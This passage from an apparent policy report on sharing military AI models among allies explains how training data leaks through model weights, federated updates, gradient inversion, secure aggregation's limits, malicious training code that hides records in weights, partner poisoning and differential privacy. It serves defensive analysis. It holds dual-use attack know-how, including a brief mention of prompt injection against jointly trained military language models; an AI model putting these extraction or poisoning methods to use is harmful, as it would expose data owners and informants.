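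Holding back the test results would not help much, because B can test the model on its own recordings. With 100 recordings of a class, B could estimate the accuracy to within about 10 points, which is enough to tell 94 per cent from 61. B could also play the same recording more and more faintly until the model no longer recognises it. That level is a clue to how faint A's training recordings were, and so to how sensitive its microphones are. B can also learn from the sampling rate in the installation instructions. If the model takes sound at 10,000 samples a second, it can use frequencies up to 5,000 hertz, and A probably has sensors that cover that range.

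Training can reduce some of these clues. The sound that reaches a microphone depends on the distance to the vessel, the depth of the water, the wind and the recording equipment. *Adversarial multi-task underwater acoustic target recognition* (2024) describes a model that learned to identify 12 classes in a public collection of recordings while ignoring these conditions. The aim was better accuracy, but B can also learn less about where A listens from a classifier that works equally well in deep and shallow water. This would hide the Birch pattern but not the list of classes.

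Close allies already treat this kind of information as highly sensitive, as Breaking Defense explained about sonobuoy data. Nicolas Groffman, a lawyer at a defence firm writing about AUKUS for Australia's Lowy Institute, adds that shared sensor data may reveal the sensor's location, range, sensitivity or acoustic library. He suggests that partners who cannot receive the raw data might get confidence levels and a way to question assessments. A few confidence levels attached to finished assessments would reveal little, but a partner with unlimited access to the model that produces them could draw up the table above for itself.

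#### If the submarines' owner gets the model

The foreign navy could learn more from a stolen copy than B could, because it can record its own submarines at every speed and depth. It would find out in an afternoon that A's classifier does not list Dogwood and often fails on Cedar near the coast, and could plan patrols accordingly. It could also use the classifier's success with Birch in deep water to guess where to look for A's microphones.

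A navy with the model could also work out which sounds give its submarines away. The calculation used for inversion shows how each part of a recording affects the score, so engineers could see which noises matter most and try to quieten the machinery that makes them. The survey *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) describes experiments in which researchers crafted inputs that fool sonar classifiers, but they altered data on a computer. Water changes a submarine's noise as the sound travels, so a subtle alteration that works on a file may fail at sea. Slowing down or taking a different route would not depend on such precision.

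All of this is possible even if nobody can recover a single recording or tell whether A used it. A model can therefore reveal the programme that collected its training data without exposing any individual record. Amaya and McDonald list hidden sensor characteristics among what an attacker might learn from a model's weights. They advise agencies to determine whether the sensitive part of the data is its content, its source or its metadata, such as resolution and location. For the sonar classifier, the main secret is the source, but a test that searches for recordings covers only the content.

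A's language model has the same weakness. If it writes detailed assessments of one ministry and vague ones of another, a user will soon notice that A has better access to the first.

### Would coarser labels or a partial model help?

A could merge its classes and send B a model that answers only "submarine" or "no submarine". This removes the list of classes, but also much of what B wanted, since a crew that has found a submarine needs to know which kind it is. A would have to retrain the model with the merged labels. If A only added up the old scores at the end, the inner layers would still separate Alder from Birch, and anyone with the weights could find that distinction. Even a retrained model might detect Alder more reliably than Cedar. B could notice this only if it had recordings of both, but the foreign navy has them, so merging the labels hides A's coverage better from B than from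 that navy.

Another option is to keep the detailed labels and leave out the class that A most wants to hide. B then cannot tell whether A has no recordings of Dogwood or is withholding them. But a classifier has to divide its probability among the classes it was trained on, so it may label a real Dogwood as a Birch, which would be worse for B's crew than no answer. An "unknown" class would reduce the danger, although it would have to work for submarines that were not in the training data.

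A could instead hide the differences in accuracy by training on only as many recordings of each class as it has of the rarest. If A has 1,000 recordings each of Alder and Birch and 10 of Cedar, it would have to throw away 1,980 of its 2,010 recordings, and the model would perform poorly on all three classes.

Finally, A could share only part of the model: the layers that turn sound into a compact numerical description (an embedding), without the final layer that assigns a class. B would then add its own final layer. A would keep the class list private, but the shared layers would still carry traces of their training data. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) tested how well attackers could rebuild a face from its embedding. When the network had been trained to recognise faces, 67 to 100 per cent of the rebuilt faces passed as the same person, depending on the attack, but the rate was far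 lower for other image networks. These attacks start from the embedding of a particular photograph, so they do not recover training data. The results do suggest that layers trained to tell individuals apart keep the details that identify them, and layers trained to tell submarines apart may do the same.

B would also lose most of the benefit if it received only the partial model. To train its own final layer, B needs labelled recordings of every class it wants to recognise, and it asked for A's model because it had none for some of those classes.

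## Keeping the data at home: federated learning and training inside the owner's systems

Premise 1, that B receives only the weights and none of the records, can fail even when the original files stay at home, although it looks like the easiest of the five to satisfy. Engineers have two ways of training a model for several countries without moving anyone's records. In federated learning, each country trains on its own data and sends out only the resulting weights. Alternatively, one country lets another's training code run on its computers and allows only the finished model to leave. But researchers have rebuilt training records from the updates that members of a federation exchange, and have written training code that hides records in a model's weights.

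### How federated averaging works

Google researchers developed federated learning for mobile phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to train models on what people type and photograph without copying it to a data centre. Their method, federated averaging, works in rounds, and countries can take the place of the phones:

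1. A coordinator sends every member the current shared model.
2. Each member trains that model on its own records, usually for many steps.
3. Each member sends its new weights to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator averages them, and the result is the shared model for the next round.

Members with more records count for more in the average:

new shared weights = Σ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here nₖ is the number of records member k holds, n is the total for all members, and wₖ is the weights member k sends back. If A has 600 recordings and B has 400, the new model is 0.6 × A's weights + 0.4 × B's weights.

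Surprisingly, averaging separately trained models can work if they start from the same weights. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights, the result performed badly. When both had started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. Every round therefore begins with a shared model. Letting members train for many steps between exchanges also cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

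For the sonar classifier, about 20 megabytes would cross the border in each direction every round. Exchanging all the weights of the language model would take 140 gigabytes, so the members would more likely train a small add-on, such as a LoRA adapter, and exchange only that.

The members reveal some information besides the weights. If B has 400 recordings and knows that its share of the average is 40 per cent, it can work out that A has 600. The members could avoid this by agreeing on fixed shares that don't depend on the size of their collections. They must also agree on a list of classes before they start, so A may have to tell B that it can contribute recordings of Cedar. Verma and colleagues count differences in labels, data formats and model designs among the main obstacles to federated learning in coalitions.

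An update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less, as McMahan and colleagues argue, but even a small part of A's data could be enough to expose an informant. Each round, A also sends back a complete model, or adapter, that has just trained on A's records alone. Anyone who receives it is in the same position as an ally to whom A has given its own model, except that they get a new copy every round.

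The series of copies makes some of the attacks easier. The coordinator holds the shared model from just before A's training and the one from just after, and the earlier model is close to the ideal reference for a membership test. The coordinator can also learn when A's data changed. If A's model is much better at recognising Cedar in May than it was in April, A probably obtained new Cedar recordings between those dates. A single transfer of a finished model would not reveal that timing.

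### Rebuilding records from updates

A gradient inversion attack works backwards from an update to the records that produced it. McMahan and colleagues had already noted that, for a simple text model, the gradient could show exactly which words a person had typed. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu and colleagues went further and reconstructed training images. Their attacker starts with a random guess, calculates the gradient that the guess would produce, and keeps adjusting the guess to reduce the difference:

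find x that minimises distance(gradient from x, gradient the member sent)

Unlike model inversion, which accepts any input that suits a class, this search is for the particular records behind one update.

For some networks the attacker can skip the search and use division. Suppose that a neuron in the first layer calculates w·x + b from a record x and passes the result on only if it is positive. If just one record in the batch activates the neuron, the gradient is

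for the weights w: c × x

for the constant b: c

where c measures how much the loss depends on that neuron. Dividing the first by the second gives x exactly. If the two gradients are (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) and 2, the record was (0.3, 0.1, 0.2). If several records activate the neuron, the division gives only a mixture of them.

*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) shows how to separate many of these mixtures. Once the attacker has recovered one record, it can calculate that record's share of the gradient and subtract it. Some other neuron may then depend on only one remaining record, which the attacker recovers in turn. The table gives the share of each batch that the attack recovered when the coordinator followed the rules and only examined what it received.

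| Type of data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| Smartphone movement readings (HARUS) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The movement readings are the closest of these to sonar data. When the coordinator could tamper with the model before sending it out, and had one batch of similar data to tune it with, it recovered all of the movement readings in batches of up to 512. The attack found the most unusual records first, which for A might include its only recording of a rare submarine.

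These experiments favored the attacker. The network had two layers and random weights, and each member sent the gradient from a single training step. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave federated averaging, in which members take many training steps between exchanges, to future work.

#### Text

Adapters do not reliably hide training text. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on models of up to 7 billion weights whose owners trained only small adapters. The attack checks each word in the model's vocabulary against the gradient to find which words the batch contained, then assembles them into sentences, using the gradients of other adapters to test each candidate. On a scale of 0 to 100 for overlap with the original text, the reconstructions scored above 99 for batch sizes up to 128. Five of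 the seven authors work at China's National University of Defense Technology, so interest in the problem extends beyond Western militaries.

The attack applies directly only to one common type of adapter. *MineGrad* (2026) describes an attack on LoRA itself that reconstructed text almost perfectly from the updates of four older language models, though results worsened as the texts grew longer. Chen tested only single sentences and short film reviews, while A's reports run to 1,000 words. *SOMP* (2026) reports that earlier text attacks were weakest on long passages and large batches, and that its own method improves on them most in those cases.

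#### How much of this would happen in practice

Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested the search-based attack on modern image networks, assuming a coordinator that follows the rules. They concluded that reconstruction is improbable in well-optimised systems, even when an update comes from a single image. Three object detectors resisted the attack under normal training, but one of them, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable when members trained it with its layers in the mode meant for ordinary use.

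Most of these researchers work for Scaleout, a Swedish company that sells federated learning. Their study doesn't cover coordinators that tamper with the model, attackers who have learned from similar data, or text data. B would have similar data, because its navy also records submarines.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, compared three families of attack and found that federated averaging with many local steps resists the search-based kind. Their theoretical bound on the reconstruction error grows with the square root of the batch size and of the image resolution, and they found that a well-trained model leaks less than an untrained one. Tampering by the coordinator worked better, but they consider it easy to detect because it changes the model. Detection may now be harder, because *ARES* (2026) describes a tampering attack that works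 at realistic batch sizes without altering the model's architecture. A member would have to inspect the weights as well as the architecture.

A can therefore make exact reconstruction from its updates much harder by starting from a well-trained model, using large batches, training for many steps before sending anything, and checking what the coordinator sends. But if the extra steps mean more passes over the same records, the finished model will probably memorise more of them, making it riskier to share even though the updates are better protected.

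### Secure aggregation

The coordinator needs only the total of the members' updates, so it doesn't have to see any single one. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that hides the individual updates from the coordinator. Each pair of members agrees on a secret random number for every weight. One member adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel when the coordinator adds up the updates.

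Suppose three countries want to add their values for one weight, which are 50 for A, 20 for B and 30 for C. A and B agree on the number 700, A and C on 150, and B and C on 400.

| Member | Own value | Masks | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | +700, +150 | 900 |
| B | 20 | −700, +400 | −280 |
| C | 30 | −150, −400 | −520 |
| Total | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The coordinator gets the correct total but can't work out any of the three values. In the real protocol, the numbers wrap around at a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock, which makes each masked value look completely random. If members drop out partway, their masks would normally fail to cancel, but the protocol can handle losing up to a third of the members. With about 1,000 members and a million weights, the protocol less than doubles the traffic.

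Bonawitz and colleagues promise to hide everything "except what is learnable from the aggregate value itself". They had in mind perhaps 10,000 phones in each round, where the total reveals that somebody typed a certain word but not who. The total reveals far more when only two or three allied countries contribute to it.

#### Two partners

If A and B are the only members, secure aggregation gives A no protection from B. B receives the average and knows its own weights, so it can subtract them:

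A's weights = (average − 0.4 × B's weights) / 0.6

Suppose A's model has a share of 0.6 in the average and B's has 0.4, and one weight is 0.50 in A's model and 0.20 in B's. The average is 0.38. B subtracts its own contribution of 0.08, divides the remaining 0.30 by 0.6 and gets 0.50. B can recover A's model exactly by doing the same for every other weight. If A keeps the shares secret, B still knows how A's weights differ from its own, up to a single scale factor that is the same for every weight. B could try different values of that factor until the resulting model works well.

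Better encryption cannot fix this, because B is entitled to the average and already has everything else in the formula. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks* (2026) excludes the two-member case as trivial, since each member necessarily learns the other's input.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish health project with this structure, in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The privacy regulator concluded that the weights each provider produced might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues present the case as a warning against deciding without good evidence about the risk, but their own evidence concerns images, while the project used tables of patient data. The regulator has since become more favourable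 to federated learning where a project has assessed its particular risks.

#### Three or more partners

With more members, the protection depends on how many of them collude. According to *An Efficient and Multi-private Key Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2023), its scheme protects individual updates as long as at least two members do not collude. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) proves that colluding members learn only the sum of the honest members' updates. In an alliance of five, three colluding members would therefore learn only the sum of the other two members' updates, but four would learn the fifth member's update exactly.

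A sum of two updates may be easy to separate into each country's share if the countries contribute different kinds of data. If A is the only member with microphones in the Pacific, its partners can guess who supplied the recordings of a class that stays there. The phones in Google's design were anonymous among many others, but allies know a good deal about one another's geography and equipment.

Training also takes many rounds, and secure aggregation protects each one separately. *Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning* (2021) warns that a coordinator can reconstruct an individual model from the totals of several rounds. This might happen, for example, if A misses a round late in training, when the other members' models are barely changing. The difference between the totals with and without A would then roughly equal A's contribution.

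*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) sets an upper limit on how much information the total itself contains about one member's data. According to the summary in *ACCESS-FL* (2024), that limit falls as more members join, while the measured leakage rises with the number of rounds. An alliance has few members, so its limit is comparatively high. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) adds that the limit applies to average leakage and does not bound the worst case. A low average would not reassure A if the report naming its informant were the exception.

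### What the finished model still contains

Secure aggregation hides only the updates, even with a thousand honest members. Every member receives the finished model, which was trained on everyone's records and may have memorised some. *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that the final model can still reveal information about a member's weights and, through them, its data. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), a medical study across several institutions, makes the same point about patients, so it runs a membership test on the results it releases.

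The main limit of federated learning for country A is that it can satisfy premise 1 without doing anything for premises 2 and 3. B ends up holding the weights, so it can run the extraction, membership and inference attacks just as it could if A had trained the model alone and sent it over. Mixing in other countries' records may dilute A's, or make it harder to tell whose records they were, but adding B's reports to the training data does not make the model less likely to memorize a report that names an informant. Members can add random noise to their updates to limit what any one record contributes, but this makes the model less accurate.

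#### A partner that corrupts the training

Federated learning also creates a risk that A would not face if it trained alone, because each partner's updates change the shared model. Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Loss Landscape Poisoning* that a dishonest partner can use its updates to make the model memorise other partners' secrets without having seen them.

Researchers set up federations of ten members, one of them dishonest, and trained nine language models of 82 million to 13 billion weights. The honest members' data included 100 invented secrets, such as identity and credit card numbers. The dishonest member knew the format of the records but not the secrets. The researchers then gave each finished model the text leading up to a secret and counted how often it assigned the right answer a probability above 50 per cent. This happened for 0 to 7 per cent of the secrets,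 depending on the model, when all ten members were honest, and for 83 to 100 per cent when one was dishonest. Scores on six standard tests of ability barely changed for most of the models, so the other members would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Some of the conditions favoured the attacker. Members made ten passes over their data in each of 80 rounds, far more training than in a typical fine-tuning project, and the secrets were numbers in a predictable format. An informant's name in ordinary prose might be harder to target. But the dishonest member had only a tenth of the influence on the shared model, whereas in an alliance of three it might have a third. B may also know the format of A's reports, because A sends it some of them.

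Secure aggregation makes it harder to catch a partner who sabotages the model, since nobody can inspect individual updates. Unless the members find a technique that does both, they must choose between hiding their updates from one another and checking them for sabotage. Attackers can also target the model after training. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025) describes four ways in which an attacker could manipulate a jointly trained military language model through its inputs, and recommends that the partners govern such models together.

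### When an outsider's training code visits the data

A country can also keep its records on its own computers and let an outsider bring the training software, as companies do on Ukraine's Avengers Labs. Nobody outside the country receives anything, including model updates, until the model is finished. But an outsider that writes the training code also decides what the code stores in the weights.

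*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) tests training inside the owner's systems when the supplier of the training code is malicious. The data owner runs the code in a sealed environment with no network connection, so the supplier never sees the data or the training. The owner then checks that the model is accurate and doesn't perform much worse on new examples than on its training data, and releases it.

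Small changes to an ordinary training program can make a model leak its training data. If the supplier will later obtain the weights, the program can hide the data in their least significant digits, which hardly affect the model's answers, or encode it in the pattern of positive and negative weights. In one experiment, a text classifier leaked 70 per cent of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy.

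The attack also worked when the supplier could only query the finished model. In that case the program adds artificial examples to the training set, with labels that encode the secret data. The supplier then submits the same examples as queries and reads the data from the model's answers. Using this method, Song and colleagues recovered 17 complete faces from a model that only labels a face as male or female and so reveals one bit per query.

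Country A's language model would have plenty of room for such a message. If the code could use one bit of each of the model's 70 billion weights, it could hide 8.75 gigabytes, enough to hold all 100,000 reports more than 14 times over. One bit from each of the sonar classifier's 5 million weights would hold only about 31 seconds of sound, so a malicious supplier would have to choose what to steal from the recordings. A list of dates and positions might be enough, and would take up much less room than sound.

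Data that a supplier has hidden in the weights is harder to find than data the model has merely memorised. Only someone who knows the code can extract it, so an audit that prompts the model with text from the records would probably miss it. A security audit like the one at Avengers Labs would miss it too, because the data leaves in the file that the owner has agreed to release.

A can best protect itself by writing the training code, or reviewing it thoroughly, and letting the outsider supply only the network's design. Song and colleagues point out that this may be impossible with proprietary software, and that attackers can tamper with widely used open-source libraries. Rounding the weights before release would erase a message hidden in their last digits but not one hidden in their signs. The Pentagon would face the same risk under its plan to place companies' models in government data centres.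 If a company provides the training software and later gets the weights back, the department has to trust the company's code as well as its staff.

### Coalition research and fielded systems

Military researchers have studied federated learning for years, mostly in the laboratory. The best-documented effort is DAIS ITA, an American and British government research programme that brought together the US Army Research Laboratory, Britain's Dstl, IBM and several universities. Verma and colleagues describe a simple version in which partners exchange training data and each decides which of the others' records to accept. In a more advanced version, partners exchange models they have trained locally, which they may have to convert into a common form before combining them. A partner can accept all or part of another's model, depending on the model's quality. Their work also covers how to value each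 partner's contribution and how to allow for different levels of trust.

DAIS ITA's *One Shot Federation for Coalition Model Sharing* describes a method the programme developed for military networks that are slow or often fail. Each partner sends a summary of how its data is distributed instead of the data itself. A server generates artificial examples from the summaries and trains a model on them, so the partners need not be online at the same time. But country A would have to send a summary of how its recordings are distributed, such as how many it has of each class and from what depths, and this is among the facts it most wants to hide. The programme rated the method as a "laboratory demonstration, level 3", which on the usual nine-level scale is far from a system that forces can use.

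Work on language models is at an earlier stage. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a doctoral dissertation by a former naval officer, argues that armed forces rely too much on commercial generative models that do not fit their needs. It proposes federated learning as a secure way for them to build their own models together.

The Estonian security company Cybernetica has argued for pilot projects among allies. Its 2023 report, Bogdanov's *On Collaborative Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Operations Between Allies*, suggests starting with a low-risk joint study of aggregated health statistics from Europe and the United States. Cybernetica sells the kind of technology such pilots would use. The US Office of Naval Research Global was already funding one of its projects, which develops cryptographic methods for training AI systems among allies.

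With support from DIANA, NATO's programme for new defence technology, Scaleout, the company behind much of the sceptical study of gradient inversion, runs FEDAIR, a project on federated learning for networks of drones and sensors. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports, from a company statement, that Scaleout has joined with AI Verse, a French producer of artificial training images. AI Verse would supply images for training the first version of a model, which would then keep learning in the field from footage that stays where it was recorded. The article also says that Sweden's defence minister has presented Scaleout's platform as deployed in active defence programmes, but it doesn't name them or mention any in which several countries train one model together.

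AUKUS is closer to use in the field because its partners already run shared models on aircraft and plan a toolbox for retraining them. But the three governments have not said whether that toolbox will keep each navy's recordings at home.

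## Differential privacy: a provable limit on what one record reveals

Differential privacy limits what a finished model retains from any one record, whereas federated learning and sealed data centres only control who sees the records. It is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record would change the likelihood of any training result by no more than a stated amount. The guarantee would hold even against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it is useful to country A only if the stated amount is small and "one record" matches what A needs to hide.

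### The definition

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006. Training involves chance, for example in the order in which the software picks the records, so the same data could produce many different models. Let M be the training procedure, D a dataset that includes a certain report, and D′ the same dataset without it. S is any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

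Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. In words, including the report makes any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. The factor e^ε is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, 7.4 when ε is 2, 148 when ε is 5 and nearly 3,000 when ε is 8.

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) recommends a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise the guarantee can be worthless. If A skipped training and published one of its 100,000 reports at random, it would still satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/100,000.

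S can be any outcome that worries A, such as B working out the informant's name from the model. Suppose B would have a 0.1 per cent chance of naming the informant from a model trained without the informant's report. If ε is 2, including the report raises that chance to at most 0.74 per cent, ignoring δ. Because S can be any outcome, the same inequality limits both extraction and membership inference.

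Differential privacy also bears on premise 4, that the protection must last. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves that processing a result further, without going back to the data, cannot weaken the guarantee. B can therefore fine-tune the model, subtract the public weights from it, or keep it until 2051 without weakening it. Abadi and colleagues assume an attacker who holds the weights, knows exactly how the training worked and may control all the other records.

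### Training with noise

Abadi's method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), changes ordinary training in a few places. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It picks a random sample of the records, giving each one the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each record in the sample.
3. It measures the length of each gradient and shrinks any that is longer than a fixed limit C down to length C. Researchers call this clipping.
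4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total for every weight, and divides by the sample size.
5. It moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, as usual.

Suppose C is 1 and the model has only two weights. A routine report has the gradient (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5 and stays unchanged. A report with an unusual name has the gradient (6, 8), which has length 10, so the software shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C. If σ is 4 and the sample contains 1,000 reports, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.004 for each weight. No single report can move the average by more than 0.001, but a pattern that all 1,000 reports share can move it by up to 1, so the model can still learn what the reports have in common.

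Every step reveals a little more about the records, so A has to calculate the total. The simplest method is to add up the ε and δ of each step. Kairouz and colleagues recount the standard result that k uses of an (ε, δ) procedure are together at worst (kε, kδ). Over thousands of steps, this sum becomes too large to be useful. Abadi and colleagues found a tighter calculation that accounts for the exact shape of the noise and the fact that most steps don't use any given record. With a 1 per cent sample, σ = 4, δ = 1/100,000 and 10,000 steps, which would be 100 passes over A's reports, they calculate an ε of about 1.26. The best earlier method gave 9.34 for the same training.

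The total also covers later releases. If A trains a new version of its model each year on the old reports and some new ones, with ε = 2 each time, a report used in five versions may end up with an ε as high as 10.

### The limit on membership tests

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership tests. Let S be the set of models for which B's test answers "yes, A used this report". If A did use it, the probability of that answer is the true-positive rate. If A didn't, it is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the inequality gives

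true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

This holds for every test, including the likelihood-ratio test that Carlini and colleagues developed. Kairouz and colleagues show the converse, that a procedure is differentially private if it limits both kinds of error in this way for every test.

A positive result also multiplies the odds that A used the report by at most e^ε. If 1 per cent of B's candidates are members, the odds start at 1 to 99. With ε = 2 they rise to at most 7.4 to 99, so B can be at most about 7 per cent confident. The table ignores δ.

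| ε | Most members a test can catch at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Highest possible confidence in a positive result, if 1% of candidates are members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 14.8% | 60% |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 97% |

With ε = 2, A could confidently tell a foreign ministry's cable writers that the model will not show conclusively whether A intercepted their message. With ε = 8, the limit is so weak that it would not rule out even the 98.1 per cent detection rate of Ilić and colleagues' test.

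### What counts as one record

The guarantee protects one record, and the developer decides what a record is. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights, with differential privacy from the start, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports that two copies of a sequence count as two separate records, and that the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. One of A's reports is about 1,300 tokens long, so it would spread over two or three sequences.

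The guarantee weakens with every extra record that contains the same secret. Suppose ten reports describe one meeting. Removing one report can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to e², so removing all ten can change it by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. The meeting therefore has an ε of 20, which offers no meaningful protection. The δ term also grows, and if it starts at 1 in 100,000, it passes 100 per cent by the seventh report. Intelligence agencies look for this kind of repetition because they trust a fact more when several sources report it.

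Google found no memorised text when it tested about a million of VaultGemma's training samples. An independent study by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested some 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public training set. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, against 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary Google model trained on the same mixture of data. With five attempts per passage, the rates rose to 9.8 and 13.6 per cent. Google's guarantee still holds, because it covers one sequence at a time, but text that recurs often enough can be memorised despite the noise.

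#### A source, a programme or a country

A could instead treat everything from one informant as a single record. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares two ways to protect all of one person's records. The first, group privacy, uses the multiplication above, so each report needs a much smaller ε. The second combines each person's contribution before clipping it, so someone with 300 reports can't move the weights further than someone with one.

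The second way suits A better, but it needs many informants. If A's 100,000 reports come from 500 informants, a 1 per cent sample contains 5 informants instead of 1,000 reports. With the same clipping limit and the same σ, the noise in the average is 200 times as large. A would have to use larger samples or accept either a larger ε or a much worse model.

Even this unit does not fully protect some secrets, such as a meeting that two informants describe, because it protects each informant separately. Grouping the reports by event would be difficult, since one report often covers several events.

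Applying the guarantee to a whole collection programme, such as a line of seabed microphones, conflicts with the model's purpose. A small ε for the whole programme means that A would be nearly as likely to get the same model without any of the programme's recordings. If the microphones supplied A's only recordings of the Cedar class, a model that met this standard could not recognise Cedar.

The same applies to government C, which supplied a few thousand of the reports. If A protected C's whole contribution with a small ε, the model would hardly benefit from it, so A might as well leave C's reports out. Protecting a whole participant makes more sense in a large federation. ORNL, the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has worked with Argonne National Laboratory on a method that does this. It groups participants by how much privacy they need, so that one participant's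 strict rules don't mean the heaviest noise for everyone. An alliance of three or four countries has too few members to hide one member's contribution among the others'.

### The cost in accuracy

The noise has a fixed size, so developers dilute it by averaging over very large samples. Google used about 518,000 sequences in each of VaultGemma's 100,000 training steps. A's collection would fill only about 127,000 such sequences, so each step used about four times as much text as A owns. Calculating a separate gradient for every record also takes far more memory and time than ordinary training, according to *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026).

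The resulting model was about as able as one from 2019. The table, from Sinha and colleagues, shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B (private) | Gemma 3 1B (ordinary) | GPT-2 1.5B (ordinary, 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

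*JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that the company has since privately fine-tuned larger models, with several billion weights, on thousands of machines. The largest model the paper reports pretraining privately is VaultGemma.

#### Private fine-tuning of a public model

Country A would do the same. It would download a model already trained on public text and use DP-SGD only when training it further on the secret reports. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, since the original training data has no protection. This matters to a hospital worried about personal details on the internet, but much less to A, which has no duty to keep public text secret, unless some of its own reports have leaked online and ended up in the model's public training data.

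The accuracy of privately fine-tuned models varies a lot. Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 and tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another, a task with three possible answers. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell from 86.5 to 73.8 per cent, and Llama 3.2 1B's from 78.8 to 47.4 per cent. They used only 64 examples per step, which is few for private training, so a developer who chose the settings for DP-SGD would probably lose less accuracy. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found that private fine-tuning still improved models on the new material and did not noticeably harm them on other text.

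Differential privacy most impairs a model's ability to learn new facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on science and AI chosen because they were newer than its original training data. They then had it write articles on AI products that didn't exist when it was first trained, and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported. The public model scored 32.9 per cent before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 37.7 per cent, and private fine-tuning with ε = 16 raised it to 33.8 per cent. With ε = 8 the score was 31.6 per cent, so the model had learned nothing measurable about these products. It still retained facts from its original training despite the noise added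 during private fine-tuning.

In a second experiment, Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must recur for a model to learn it. They trained the much smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, in 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass. With ε = 30, a fact had to occur 60 times per pass. With ε = 13 or less, the model did not learn even the facts that occurred 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, and a larger collection would allow less noise for the same ε, so A should not take 900 as a threshold.

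The private models also filled gaps in what they had learned with false claims, because the noise had spread their probabilities over more of the possible next words. An assessment from such a model could look complete but contain invented details that B's analysts could not easily spot.

A can expect a privately fine-tuned model to learn the format and vocabulary of its reports and perhaps some of its analysts' habits of reasoning, but few of the facts that occur in only one report. That may suit A well if A wants to give B a drafting tool, but it won't serve the purpose if B wants to learn what A knows.

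### Is a weak guarantee worth having?

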